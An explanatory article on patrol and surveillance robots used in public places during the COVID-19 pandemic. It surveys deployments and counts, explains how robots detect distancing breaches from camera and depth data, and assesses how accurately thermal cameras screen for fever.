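# Patrol and surveillance robots in public places during the COVID-19 pandemic

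## What were pandemic patrol robots, and how common were they?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, police forces, park authorities and other public bodies used mobile robots with cameras and loudspeakers to watch public places and remind people of the health rules. In April 2020, for example, Singapore's national water agency, the Public Utilities Board, sent a car-like robot called O-R3 around Bedok Reservoir. It played a recorded message telling visitors that gatherings were not allowed and that they should not loiter, ending with "Stay safe, stay home" (Government Technology, *Question of the Day for 04302020*, 2020). Its 360-degree camera shared data with officers. The patrols ended on 17 August, according to Victoria (2020) on the website of Singapore's media development authority.

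A patrol robot is a mobile ground robot that moves through a place to observe it and report on or speak to the people there. People also call these machines surveillance robots or police robots, depending on the setting. Drones did much of the same work from above, but the surveys count them separately. Bendel's *Der Einsatz von Servicerobotern bei Epidemien und Pandemien* (2020), a German-language review of service robots in epidemics, places patrol robots in a wider family of security robots, which relieve or replace human guards and report anything unusual.

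The robots' bodies varied a good deal. Some rolled, while Spot, made by the American company Boston Dynamics, walked on four legs. Their equipment varied less. *Liaison, safeguard, and well-being* (Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer, 2022), a survey of robots used during the pandemic, lists ordinary cameras, thermal cameras (which estimate surface temperature from infrared radiation), lights, loudspeakers, microphones, and the means to record video or transmit it live. In some cases staff also had video analytics, software that finds people, objects or behaviour in camera images.

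All of this depended on a radio link. Tunisia's interior ministry put a robot called PGuard on the streets of Tunis in March 2020. It used Wi-Fi or a 4G mobile network, so its operator could be almost any distance away, according to a director of the manufacturer, Enova Robotics, in *Tunisia uses robots to police lockdown and tell people to stay home* (Speakman Cordall, 2020). The Chinese company Gosuncn used 5G. According to the trade publication Mobile Europe, its police robots could send all their data to a command centre, the room or dashboard where staff receive video and alerts and decide what to do. Batteries also limited how far robots could go. O-R3 could at first travel only about one kilometre, though its operators were extending this to four, according to RTÉ's *Robot patrols Singapore park to push social distancing*.

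When a patrol robot's cameras picked up a possible risk, the response came through either remote operation or a pre-programmed response. Under remote operation, a person at a distance drives the robot or speaks through it, using its cameras and microphones, as in the Tunis patrols. In a pre-programmed response, the robot's software acts when a set condition holds. For example, it might alert staff or play a recorded message when it finds a distancing breach, meaning that two or more people have stayed closer together than the rule allows for longer than a set time. Some robots needed neither method because they played the same recording to whoever was nearby. Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer class this as general safety advice, compare it to a public announcement, and found it in 53 of their cases.

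Press descriptions often blurred these differences. Government Technology called O-R3 autonomous, while RTÉ called it remotely controlled. Both could be right, since many of the robots were semi-autonomous, meaning they could do part of the task alone, such as following a route, while a person supervised or took over. PGuard's creator said it could run by itself or under an operator, and Gosuncn's robots drove themselves but also accepted human control. Readers therefore can't reliably tell from these descriptions who was making the decisions on a given patrol.

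### Why authorities wanted them

In the spring of 2020 governments introduced distancing, mask and quarantine rules that all needed policing at once, for months on end, in parks, airports, shopping centres, workplaces and clinics. *Making Sense of the Robotized Pandemic Response* (Barfoot, Burgner-Kahrs et al., 2020), a white paper from the University of Toronto's robotics institute, argues that a city or region can quickly reach the limits of its enforcement capacity. Singapore's police, for example, had more than 3,000 officers on pandemic duty when they sent two MATAR 3.0 robots to two dormitories to supplement the officers' foot patrols. The robots could follow patrol routes without supervision. An assistant superintendent described their job to Shah (2020), in *Supporting COVID 19 Operations with Patrol Robots and UAVs*, as "a deterrent role".

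The other reason was to reduce infection, since an officer who breaks up a group or takes temperatures by hand may catch the virus or pass it on. The Singapore government gave both reasons when it tried out Spot in a park in May 2020. GovTech's *NParks and SNDGG trial SPOT robot for safe distancing operations* said that remote control would reduce the number of people needed for patrols and limit physical contact between staff, volunteers and visitors. Gosuncn said its robots were meant to spare police the risk of close-up temperature checks.

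Agencies and manufacturers gave these reasons at launch, before anyone could have measured whether the robots saved staff or reduced infections. Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer note that robot companies also quickly saw a marketing opportunity, and that several gained publicity by lending or giving machines to hospitals and care homes for free. Tunisia's interior ministry had received some of its PGuard robots as donations, according to The National's *Tunisia 'robocop' enforces coronavirus lockdown*. Donated robots are easier to approve, since buying one can cost over 100,000 euros.

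Lockdown also made patrol robots easier to use, because many public places were nearly empty in 2020. Robots have difficulty driving on busy pavements, and Bendel considers security robots a delicate matter in districts already crowded with pedestrians and cyclists.

### Where the machines came from

Few of these robots were new. Enova Robotics designed PGuard for security patrols in hard-to-reach places such as industrial sites, mountains and desert. It first produced the robot in 2015 and sold it mostly to companies abroad. Gosuncn's patrol robots went on sale in 2016. In *Robots on patrol help fight coronavirus* (Li, 2020), Gosuncn's general manager said the company quickly developed new applications for them after the outbreak. By early February 2020, one was checking passers-by for fever and missing masks outside a shopping mall in Guangzhou. O-R3 had been in a trial with the water agency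 since late 2019, watching plants and reservoirs.

Bendel points out that Spot, unlike the K3 and K5 from the Californian company Knightscope, was not designed as a security robot. Boston Dynamics had begun selling it to businesses and governments only in 2019. Bendel adds that its build and jerky movements were likely to look threatening to park visitors.

Robots mostly took on these new duties through added software, a sensor or a recording. Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer conclude that most of the functions they found were technically available before the pandemic, and that programmers then adapted them to detect masks or distance. Barfoot and colleagues describe existing driving, walking and flying machines turned into "mobile speakers". When they graded how ready each technology was, they put some fully mature machines in the class that still needed pilot trials, because nobody had yet studied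 how well the machines did their new jobs. Years of guarding an industrial site, for example, do not show that a robot can manage a crowd in a park.

### Counting the robots

Two research teams tried to count the robots used during the pandemic. Both worked from published reports but differed on what to include.

Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer studied social robots, which are built to interact with people. Between March and November 2020, they reviewed more than 1,000 documents (news stories, technology blogs, manufacturers' websites and social media accounts, and research papers) and looked for further sources on each case. To enter the database, a robot had to have a body, be able to move or gesture, communicate with people at least minimally, and operate at least partly on its own. It also had to have been deployed or adapted because of COVID-19. The researchers relaxed these rules for a few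 remotely driven robots, either because they had no other case from a robot's country or because the robot did something no other robot in the database did.

The final dataset contained 240 deployments of 86 models in 41 countries, and China had the most, with 56. Robots did surveillance and patrolling in 45 deployments, involving 20 models. They enforced protective measures, such as by checking for masks at a door or telling people to keep apart, in 67 deployments, involving 25 models. These two figures shouldn't be added together, because the robot had more than one function in 190 of the 240 deployments and could be counted in both categories.

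The park patrol robots that drew media attention were unusual. Only 8 of the survey's 240 deployments were in outdoor public spaces such as parks or streets, compared with 122 in hospitals. Each deployment has a single location in the database, so even if all eight were patrols, they would make up less than a fifth of the 45 patrol cases. The other patrol robots worked in places like hospitals, shops, offices, airports and stations, and were often small indoor machines such as Temi, the most common robot in the survey.

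The second team included drones. For *Applications of Robots for COVID-19 Response*, Murphy, Gandudi and Adams (2020) searched the press, social media and the scientific literature weekly from 27 March to 4 July 2020. From 262 reports they extracted 203 "instances" in 33 countries. An instance is one robot doing one job, so a hospital robot with three jobs counts three times, however many news stories cover it. The team left out laboratory demonstrations but kept trials in real workplaces and robots due to start work by a stated date.

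Public safety was the largest category, with 74 of the 203 instances, of which 56 involved drones and 18 involved ground robots. The gap was widest in quarantine enforcement, the work that most resembles a police patrol, where Murphy and colleagues found 33 uses of drones and 2 of ground robots. Quarantine enforcement mainly meant officers looking for large groups and sometimes warning them through a loudspeaker.

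Two is probably too low a count for patrol robots as a class. A robot like O-R3, which mostly broadcast reminders, would fit better among the 6 instances of public announcements, and one that checked people for fevers would fall among the 7 instances of thermal sensing. The total would be 15 if all 13 of those were ground robots, but it must be lower because drones did some of that work. Many of the remaining ground robots in the category sprayed disinfectant.

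Price partly explains the gap. Barfoot and colleagues give a price of about 2,000 dollars for a small drone with a loudspeaker and about 75,000 for Spot. A police force could have bought around fifty such drones for the price of one PGuard. Murphy and colleagues also think that the low cost and easy availability of consumer drones most likely helped agencies find new uses for them. The same drone could carry a camera or a loudspeaker as needed, whereas most ground robots had been built for a single kind of task.

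*An Analysis of International Use of Robots for COVID-19* (Murphy, Amin and colleagues, 2021) extends the team's search to a full year and reports 338 instances in 48 countries between 24 January 2020 and 23 January 2021. Of these, 219 used ground robots, 117 used drones and 2 used boats. Public safety was still the largest category, with 98 instances, but its share had fallen from 36 to 29 per cent, perhaps partly because the researchers regrouped their categories between the two papers. They judged that 78 per cent of instances used an existing, proven robot for a familiar kind of job, but that figure covers every sort of robot, including hospital carts and delivery drones. The better evidence on patrol robots is in the earlier paper, where 15 of the 18 public-safety ground robots were commercially available models.

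The two teams' totals measure different things. Murphy's team included police drones and disinfection robots with no voice or other social feature, which Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer left out. They counted a robot that greeted visitors, checked their temperature and patrolled the lobby as one deployment, while Murphy's team could count it as several instances. The surveys are also not independent, because they drew on much the same press coverage. PGuard, Spot and Knightscope's machines appear in both.

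That shared reliance on the press is the main weakness. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that journalists write about what is new and photogenic, so an animal-like robot on trial in a few places may get more attention than disinfection robots at work in hundreds of hospitals. Their searches used English keywords. They argue that this limited the harm less than it might seem, since posts in other languages often contain the words "robot" and "COVID", but the searches could easily have missed local reports from China or the Arab world. Their 2020 paper does not name O-R3 among its ground robots, although O-R3 had coverage in Ireland and the United States. Either the search missed it or nobody identified the model. The paper lists PGuard as a single instance, although the Tunisian ministry had several of the robots. The counts therefore do not give the number of machines in service.

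The evidence on what the robots achieved is even weaker. Murphy and colleagues found that reports often did not indicate how long a robot was in use or how well it worked, and they accept that some of their 338 instances were probably working demonstrations rather than regular service. A robot that drove past a camera crew for one afternoon counts the same as one that patrolled every day for four months. Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer call their sample unrepresentative, say they could not assess performance, and note that press releases tended to be favourable.

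Both searches also ended long before the pandemic did. During the Shanghai lockdown of March and April 2022, more than a year after the later search ended, residents filmed robot dogs walking through deserted streets, some of them with loudspeakers. Lim (2022), in *High-Tech Control in the Shanghai Lockdown*, describes a clip from the state-owned outlet The Paper in which a robot dog tells people to wear masks and wash their hands, and suggests that the authorities were keen to show off the technology.

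## How does a robot find people who stand too close together?

Many of the robots in those surveys played one recording to everybody within earshot, which requires no detection. A robot that warns only the people breaking a distancing rule must find each person in the camera image, work out where they are standing, measure the gap between every pair and check how long the gap stays too small. Then it must drive over to them without hitting anyone.

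Several research groups built robots to detect people standing too close together. The best documented is an indoor robot from the University of Maryland, which Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2021) describe in *COVID surveillance robot*. It is a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled platform, with a 15-inch screen mounted on it. Its main sensor is a depth camera, which records a colour picture and the distance to whatever appears at each pixel. A laser scanner helps it steer round obstacles, and an onboard laptop does the computing. The system can also use a wall-mounted security camera if the building has one. The robot also carries a thermal camera, which sends pictures to staff who look for signs of fever.

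### From a picture to a distance

A neural network called YOLOv3 first draws a box around each person in the colour picture. A tracking program then gives each box a number, which should stay with the same person from one picture to the next. The number lasts only while the person remains in view. The software uses no facial features, so it does not perform facial recognition, which matches a face to a known person.

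To find how far away someone is, the software lays the box over the depth picture and averages the nearest 10 per cent of the values inside it. It presumably ignores the rest because a person doesn't fill the whole box, so many of the pixels show the background. But if one person stands partly in front of another, the nearest pixels in the second person's box may belong to the first, and the software would then place both at about the same distance.

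The direction comes from where the box sits in the picture. A box in the middle is straight ahead, and a box at the edge is half the camera's field of view to one side. In between, the software assumes that the angle changes evenly from pixel to pixel:

angle = (half the image width − centre of the box) ÷ image width × field of view

Suppose the picture is 640 pixels wide and the field of view is 70°, as on the Maryland robot. Person A's box is centred on pixel 160, and A is 3.0 metres away. Person B's box is centred on pixel 400, and B is 3.4 metres away.

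- A's angle is (320 − 160) ÷ 640 × 70° = 17.5°, to the left.
- B's angle is (320 − 400) ÷ 640 × 70° = −8.75°, to the right.

Multiplying each person's distance from the robot by the cosine of their angle gives how far ahead they are, and multiplying it by the sine gives how far they are to the side. A is 2.86 metres ahead and 0.90 metres to the left. B is 3.36 metres ahead and 0.52 metres to the right. They are therefore 0.50 metres apart in depth and 1.42 metres apart sideways. By Pythagoras's theorem, the gap between them is √(0.50² + 1.42²), or about 1.5 metres, which is less than the 2 metres the rule requires.

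The simple formula treats angles as evenly spaced across the picture, which is only an approximation. In an ordinary lens, the tangent of the angle changes evenly. Recalculating with tangents puts A at 19.3° and B at 9.9° on the other side, about 1.7 metres apart. This pair is still too close, but a pair that the simple formula put at 1.9 metres might actually be following the rule.

### Borderline cases

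People pass each other in corridors all the time, so the software reports a pair only when they stay less than 2 metres apart for a set time. *COVID-Robot* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, set this time at five seconds.

The measurements also contain errors. When one person stood at known spots in front of the robot, its estimate of their position was off by up to 0.3 metres, and the error was generally larger for people further away. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues consider this acceptable. Two people exactly 2 metres apart are keeping the rule, but if the software places each of them 0.3 metres too close to the other, it measures 1.4 metres and raises a false alarm. If it places each of them 0.3 metres too far from the other, it measures 2.6 metres. In the worst case, then, any pair whose true gap is between 1.4 and 2.6 metres could be measured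 as either above or below the 2-metre limit. A and B, measured at 1.5 metres apart, might really be 2.1 metres apart.

Typical errors are much smaller than that. Errors that shift both people the same way largely cancel, and the Maryland team put the average error in the distance between two people at about 0.1 metres. With an error of that size, only pairs between about 1.9 and 2.1 metres apart are in doubt. The five-second rule prevents a single bad measurement from triggering an alert, but it can also hide a real breach. If the software requires five unbroken seconds, a pair standing 1.9 metres apart could go undetected as long as their measured distance keeps jumping above 2 metres.

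### Turning a slanted view into a floor plan

A wall-mounted security camera has no depth sensor, and it looks down at a slant. A metre of floor close to the camera covers many more pixels than a metre at the far end of the room, so nobody can read distances straight off the picture. The Maryland system converts the picture into a floor plan with a homography, a formula that maps a flat surface seen from one angle onto the same surface seen from another. It works like this:

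1. Someone marks four points on the floor that form the corners of the largest rectangle in view. In the slanted picture they make a lopsided shape, and in the floor plan they make a true rectangle.
2. The software finds the grid of nine numbers, three by three, that carries the lopsided corners onto the true ones. Only the ratios between the nine numbers matter, which leaves eight unknowns. Four corners with two coordinates each supply exactly eight equations.
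3. For each person, the software takes the middle of the bottom edge of the box as the position of the feet. It writes that point as (x, y, 1), multiplies it by the grid and divides the first two results by the third. This gives the person's place on the floor plan.
4. It measures the gap between two people on the plan in pixels and converts it to metres, using a scale that someone found by checking how many pixels make up one metre of real floor.

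This method relies on a flat floor and visible feet. If a bench hides someone's legs, the bottom of the box is too high in the picture, and the plan shows that person further from the camera than they are.

The Maryland team's wall camera hung 4 metres up and covered a 4-by-4-metre area of floor. Its position errors there were at most 0.25 metres, slightly smaller than the robot's.

Real streets are harder for the floor-plan method. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, applied it to video of real pedestrians from two raised cameras, and its typical error was 0.5 to 0.6 metres. A bigger problem was that the detector found only 43 per cent of the pedestrians in one scene and 26 per cent in the other. Using simulated robot positions, they tested decisions about whether a robot should stop for someone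 within a set distance. Missed people caused more dangerous wrong decisions than people whose positions were estimated wrongly. The same may be true of distancing rules, which also apply a cut-off to an estimated distance.

### Choosing a group and driving to it

After the software lists the pairs of people who are too close, it merges pairs that share a member. For example, if persons 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, and 4 and 5 are too close, the result is one group of three and one group of two. The published procedure has a small flaw. If the software lists the two end pairs in a queue of four people before the middle pair, it produces two overlapping groups of three instead of one group of four. This affects only the order of visits, because the robot goes to the largest standing group first.

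To reach a group, the robot heads for the member closest to the middle of the picture, since that person is least likely to walk out of view, and it updates the choice as people move. If every group is walking, the robot finds the groups coming towards it and steers to the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, so that one stop can serve several groups. If the wall camera and the robot's camera detect the same group, the robot uses the group's position from the wall camera.

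A robot moving through a crowd can run out of safe moves and stop in people's way, which engineers call the freezing robot problem. To avoid this, the Maryland robot uses a method called Frozone, which predicts where nearby walkers will be a moment later and draws an outline around the ones likely to block the way. The robot then steers around that outline. Its steering commands come from a neural network that learned by trial and error in a simulator. The team capped the robot's speed at 0.65 metres per second, about half an adult's walking pace.

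When the robot arrives, its screen shows the estimated distance between the people in the group, which explains why it has come, and then a message asking them to move apart. According to the 2020 version of the paper, the robot stays until everyone in the group has moved apart, then goes to the next largest group. If the group walks off, the robot follows.

### What the Maryland tests measured

The team marked 40 spots in its laboratory, 20 of them inside the wall camera's view. Two people stood less than 2 metres apart at one spot after another, and the team counted the spots where the system detected that they were too close.

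| Test | Wall camera alone | Robot alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stationary, both people in full view | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Robot stationary, one person half hidden | 20 | 7 | 27 |
| Robot stationary, one person more than half hidden | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| Robot patrolling, one person half hidden or more | 20 | 20 | 40 |

A stationary robot did badly when one person blocked its view of the other. Patrolling solved this, because the robot drove up and down the room in parallel strips and eventually got a clear view. When people stood still, the patrolling robot also reached every group it had detected.

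These numbers mostly reflect how much of the floor the cameras covered. The robot worked outside the wall camera's area, so the last column is the sum of the other two. The test also could not produce a false alarm, because every spot had a real breach.

In a second test, between two and six people walked about at random for a minute while the patrolling robot and the wall camera watched. The team repeated each arrangement five times, and the system detected between 88 and 96.5 per cent of the breaches. Bigger groups were easier to detect, since the cameras need to catch only some of the members. The system scored highest, at 96.5 per cent, when six people walked in two groups of three, and scored 89 per cent when six people walked in three pairs. The score is the number of breaches detected in each second divided by the actual number. A false alarm could therefore make up for a missed breach,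 so the figure is probably only a rough guide.

The hardest case was someone walking across the view of a robot that could only turn on the spot. Turning at its top speed, the robot kept a person in view for nearly the whole of a 5-metre walk at 0.75 metres per second, but at 1 metre per second it lost them after 2.8 seconds. A breach in the 2020 paper must last five seconds, so two people walking past too close together could leave the robot's view before they counted as one. The robot also lost people who made sudden sharp turns, unless the wall camera was following them too.

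Sathyamoorthy and colleagues say that pandemic restrictions limited them to indoor settings with few or moderate numbers of people. They tried the robot alone in lobbies and narrow corridors and report that it coped, but the scores all come from the controlled tests. When measuring computing time, they used cardboard cutouts to bring the crowd up to 13.

They also admit that the system doesn't distinguish strangers from people who live together. Their 2020 paper describes distancing as a rule for people from different households, but the system would count a family out for a walk as a breach and give them the message. Better cameras won't fix this, because images don't show whether people live together.

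### A four-legged robot outdoors

Most parks and pavements have no wall cameras that a robot could use. A team mainly from universities in Hong Kong and Shenzhen therefore put all the sensors and computers on the robot itself (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2020, *Autonomous Social Distancing in Urban Environments using a Quadruped Robot*). They used Laikago, a four-legged robot that can climb steps. Its four colour cameras each cover 80°, which together gives a nearly complete view around the robot. A 16-beam laser scanner measures distances in three dimensions. One onboard computer processes the images, and another handles mapping and steering.

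As in Maryland, a YOLO network finds the people, but the tracking is more elaborate. The software predicts where each person will be in the next picture, using a model of how walkers avoid one another that accounts for shoulder width and people's preference for walking forwards. It then matches the predictions to the new detections, first by appearance and then by how much the boxes overlap. It estimates each person's distance roughly from the box, then refines the estimate with the laser points that fall inside the box. If the laser distance is very different from the first estimate because one person is blocking another, the software keeps the first estimate.

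Fan and colleagues accept that the resulting positions are not very accurate, and their method allows for this. The software treats each person as a dot and draws lines between people, coloured green for a safe distance, yellow for a warning and red for danger. Dots joined by yellow or red lines form a "crowd graph", which the software treats as a possible gathering. Five people standing together have ten lines between them, so one or two wrong distances will seldom break up the cluster. Two people have only one line, so in their case the method tolerates errors no better than the Maryland one. The colours depend only on distance, with no waiting time like T, so the graph is better for showing where a crowd may be forming than for judging whether a particular pair has broken a rule. The team illustrates the method on recorded scenes but gives no detection rate.

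Between gatherings the robot patrols a map made with its laser scanner. At each crossing or corner it takes the direction where a crowd is most likely. When it detects a crowd, it pauses the patrol and plans a route past as many groups as it can reach. The planning software looks for the route with the lowest score, which is the energy the trip uses, minus a weight for each group based on its size, minus the number of groups visited. If a group's weight is its head count, a detour to a group of three is worth making when it uses less than four units of energy.

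Another neural network drives the robot by turning laser readings directly into speed and direction. The team trained it in a simulator with many robots moving at once, and it worked on the real machine without adjustment. The software discards laser points lower than 30 centimetres so that a flight of steps doesn't register as a wall. In test runs of around half an hour, the robot followed a target while six people walked around a space of about 4 metres by 4. Fan and colleagues report "nearly zero collision" but give no count.

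About 5 metres from a crowd, the robot plays a recorded voice that asks people to keep their distance. The team chose the voice with a survey and then tried the robot on a campus and in a park, where about half the people it addressed followed the advice. The robot in Maryland used a silent screen, which people could read only once the robot was beside them.

### A low-cost robot with a longer view

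Walking robots like Laikago are expensive. The Maryland robot used inexpensive sensors, but its depth camera could measure the distance to people only up to about 4 metres away. *Covy* (Saaybi, Majid and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot meant to combine a low price with a longer range. The robot, built mainly at Delft University of Technology, uses a body kit that costs about 300 euros and a small computer that costs 326 euros, a small fraction of the price of Spot.

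Covy measures distance in two ways. For people nearby it uses a depth camera, much as the Maryland robot does, and averages each person's position over 20 pictures before it compares distances. If the depth camera finds nobody, Covy switches to a program called MonoLoco, which needs only an ordinary picture. MonoLoco finds the joints of a person's body and uses them to estimate how far away the person is. This extends the range from about 6 metres to 16.

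The extra range comes with much larger errors. Up to 5 metres, the depth camera's average error was below 0.4 metres. The ordinary camera did about as well at 5 metres, but at 16 metres its average error was about 2.5 metres, more than the distance the rule requires. In real rooms each method classified 82 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 96 and 92 per cent in simulation. About nine in ten of the breaches Covy reported were real, but it missed 28 to 30 per cent of actual breaches.

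Those figures come from a test in which half of the pairs were breaking the rule, and in most public places the share would be lower. The depth camera's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of the pairs who were keeping their distance. If only one pair in ten were too close, about half of all alerts would be false alarms, because far more pairs would be keeping their distance than breaking the rule.

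A slow robot also gains little from seeing a breach 16 metres away. With its most dependable steering method, Covy reached its target in 90 per cent of real-world trials but averaged 0.057 metres per second, so a 16-metre trip would take almost five minutes.

A robot can also measure closeness without approaching anyone. In Singapore, Sivanantham, Le and colleagues used a hospital transport robot called WASP to record where people gathered (*Adaptive Floor Cleaning Strategy by Human Density Surveillance Mapping*, 2021). Its software finds 25 points on each body and measures the person's distance using a small patch of the depth image at the neck, because much of a box drawn around the whole person would be background. It then draws a zone of personal space around each person and adds up the values on a heat map where zones overlap. The map directs a cleaning robot, which slows down over the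 busiest areas. In simulation, this was 14 per cent faster than cleaning the whole floor at one speed.

### What newer robots do better

The basic method had changed little by 2026, although its components had improved and it needed less computing hardware. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), on robots that move politely among people, still uses a YOLO network to find people in camera images, a tracker to follow them and a laser scanner to measure their distance. The four-legged robot in *UEREBot* (2026) runs detection and tracking on one small onboard computer, whereas Fan and colleagues needed two for their whole system.

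Estimating distance from an ordinary picture has improved too. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) describes a robot that does this with a neural network called Depth Anything V2. Optimised software raised the network's speed on the robot from under 3 pictures a second to 24. This method is still less accurate than a well-calibrated floor plan. In the street videos that Taiwo and Ekechi used, a version of the same network was off by 0.7 to 0.8 metres.

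Keeping track of who is who remains the weak point, and the waiting time T depends on it. If the tracker gives someone a new number during that time, the software treats them as a new arrival and restarts the clock for that pair. Devchich, Akhtyamov and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFT*, tested a laser-based tracker on recordings that a mobile robot had made on a university campus. On a scale of 0 to 100 that combines finding people with keeping their identities straight, it scored 38.6, and the next best published method scored 25.5. The new training method cut identity mix-ups by 60 per cent, but more than 21,000 remained in the test recordings, over half of them in the middle of a person's walk. Recognising someone after they have passed completely behind another person is still an unsolved problem. On a second set of recordings, with shorter clips and thinner crowds, the new tracker was barely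 ahead of an older one.

A robot may not need to detect every individual to steer through a crowd. Wang and Steinfeld (2026), in *LiDAR-based Crowd Navigation with Visible Edge Group Representation*, point out that detecting individuals in a crowd is error-prone because people block one another from view. Their robot treats a group as one shape, defined by the edge visible to its laser scanner. In simulated dense crowds, this was about as safe as more detailed methods and faster to compute. The idea is similar to the one behind Fan and colleagues' crowd graph, but a group's shape doesn't show whether two people inside it are 2 metres apart.

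*HiCrowd* (2026) tested a robot crossing a busy science museum on a holiday. The paper reports no collisions or freezing in 20 trials, often with around ten people in the way. A supervisor walked with the robot throughout, and it drove itself only while that person held its handle.

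## How well could a robot detect a fever or a missing mask?

Many patrol robots carried both a thermal and an ordinary camera, so that on a single round they could check for fevers, missing masks and people standing too close together. A mask shows up on any camera, but a fever is a rise in the temperature inside the body, and a thermal camera measures only skin temperature.

### How a camera estimates temperature

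Every warm object gives off infrared radiation, and it gives off more as it gets hotter. A thermal camera's sensor picks up this radiation, and software converts the amount at each pixel into a temperature using the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

radiated power per square metre = ε × σ × T⁴

T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15) and σ is a physical constant. The emissivity, ε, is the radiation a surface gives off as a fraction of what a perfect radiator would give off at the same temperature. It is about 0.98 for human skin. Skin at 37 °C gives off about 1.3 per cent more radiation than skin at 36 °C, so an error of that size in measuring the radiation makes the camera's reading wrong by about 1 °C.

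The next step is to estimate body temperature from skin temperature. Skin is nearly always cooler than the body's core because it loses heat to the air. *Clinical evaluation of fever-screening thermography* (Zhou, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2020) compared thermal images of volunteers' faces with thermometer readings from under the tongue. Depending on the measurement method, the forehead was 1.6 to 2.8 °C cooler than the mouth, and the inner corner of the eye was 1.4 to 2.4 °C cooler. The hottest point on the face came closest, at 1.2 to 1.3 °C below. The eye corner is a good place to measure because an artery from inside the head supplies it, whereas moving air easily cools the forehead.

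A fever check based on skin temperature therefore needs either a correction or a lower cut-off. The right cut-off depends on the camera. For detecting a mouth temperature of 38 °C or more, the best cut-off was 36.3 °C for one of Zhou's two cameras and 36.9 °C for the other.

Skin temperature also changes for reasons unrelated to illness. *Clinical Use of Infrared Thermography*, a review by Wnuk-Scardaccione and Bilski (2026), lists exercise, caffeine, nicotine and recent exposure to heat or cold among the causes. Exercise would often affect a robot's readings in a park, where many people jog.

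### What spoils a reading

Measuring body temperature requires an accuracy of about 0.1 °C, but most thermal cameras are accurate only to about 2 °C, according to *Statistical Study on Human Temperature Measurement by Infrared Thermography*. The usual remedy is a blackbody, a plate held at a known temperature within the camera's view. If the plate is at 35 °C and the camera reads 34.4 °C, the software adds 0.6 °C to every pixel. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, this raised the correlation between the temperature at the hottest point on the face and the temperature in the mouth from 0.70 to 0.78 with one camera and from 0.75 to 0.79 with another, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They expect the plate to matter more in places where the temperature changes quickly, and a patrolling robot would have to carry its own plate.

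A camera captures less detail of a face from farther away. Zhou's volunteers sat 0.6 to 0.8 metres from the cameras, so that each face filled at least 240 by 180 pixels. At 5 metres, the same camera would show a face about 34 pixels by 25, and the patch at the corner of the eye would shrink from 13 pixels across to about two. Each pixel would then blend the warm corner with the cooler skin around it. A lens with a narrower field of view would restore the detail but fit fewer people in the picture.

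Outdoor temperature affects thermometer readings even indoors. Hausfater, Zhao and colleagues (2008), in *Cutaneous Infrared Thermometry for Detecting Febrile Patients*, measured forehead and ear temperatures in a Paris emergency department. The gap between the two readings changed by about 0.4 °C for every 10 °C change in outdoor temperature, and by about 0.6 °C for a fifty-year difference in age.

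Angle and movement add further errors. In *Non-contact Infrared Thermometers*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says users of handheld infrared thermometers should typically hold the sensor at a right angle to the forehead while the person stays still. Even with seated volunteers, Zhou and colleagues discarded about 20 sets of images per camera because of movement.

A fixed thermal camera can detect a hot forehead on someone walking past. *Evaluation of a telethermographic system for temperature screening* describes a test in which a hospital team had people walk past a camera in single file, 2 metres apart, at one person per second. One of them held a hand warmer to the forehead, and the system detected that person in all eight attempts, but the warmers reached up to 46 °C, far hotter than any fever.

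### The claim of ten people at once

Drawing on press and company reports, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021) write in *Applications of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence, and Digital Technologies During COVID-19* that Gosuncn's police robot could take the temperatures of up to ten people at once within 5 metres. Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department published a similar claim from another supplier on its website for new technology. The entry, *Mobile Patrol Robot for Temperature Measurement and Mask Detection*, also includes a promise of "use without any environmental restrictions".

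Standards for fever screening impose many restrictions. The main technical standard, IEC 80601-2-59 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2017), covers screening individuals under controlled conditions. A companion report from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO/TR 13154, recommends measuring one person at a time at the inner corners of the eyes, as Zhou and colleagues explain. The room should be at 20 to 24 °C with relative humidity of 10 to 50 per cent.

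In April 2020 the US FDA let companies sell thermal cameras for fever checks without the usual notification, because thermometers were scarce. Its *Enforcement Policy for Telethermographic Systems* (2020) still recommended a laboratory accuracy of 0.5 °C between 34 and 39 °C, using a reference heat source, measuring one person at a time and confirming any high reading with a second thermometer. EMSD's *Temperature Measurement Patrol Robot* describes a Hong Kong robot with a claimed accuracy of 0.5 °C. That would match the FDA's limit, but the limit applies to a laboratory test of the whole system, not to readings taken on patrol.

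In March 2021, the FDA's *Improper Use of Thermal Imaging Devices* (2021) warned more explicitly that nobody had shown these systems to be accurate on several people at once, and advised against using them for mass screening. The room should have no draughts, direct sunlight or reflective surfaces, and people should take off hats and glasses. The FDA also sent warning letters to four companies in a crackdown on unapproved devices, some of them sold for measuring several people at a time.

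The FDA does not regulate robots in Guangzhou or Hong Kong, but the same physical problems arise there. A robot in a park must measure people in wind and sun, some of them wearing hats or glasses, who have not first waited 15 minutes indoors, as Zhou's volunteers had. Evidence from airports is also discouraging. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which an airport system found six feverish travellers among more than 350,000, and suggest that viewing many people at once, rather than one at a time, may partly explain the low number.

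### Accuracy in clinical studies

A fever check's sensitivity is the share of people with a fever whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without a fever whom it does not flag.

Zhou and colleagues, most of whom worked for the FDA, aimed to follow the international standards closely. Between 2016 and 2018 they recruited 596 people at a university health centre in Maryland and got usable images of about 540. They defined fever as a mouth temperature of at least 37.5 °C and used the hottest point on the face to detect it. One camera had a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 94 per cent, and the other had 94 and 89 per cent. When the threshold was 38 °C, both cameras detected every fever, with specificities of 93 and 98 per cent.

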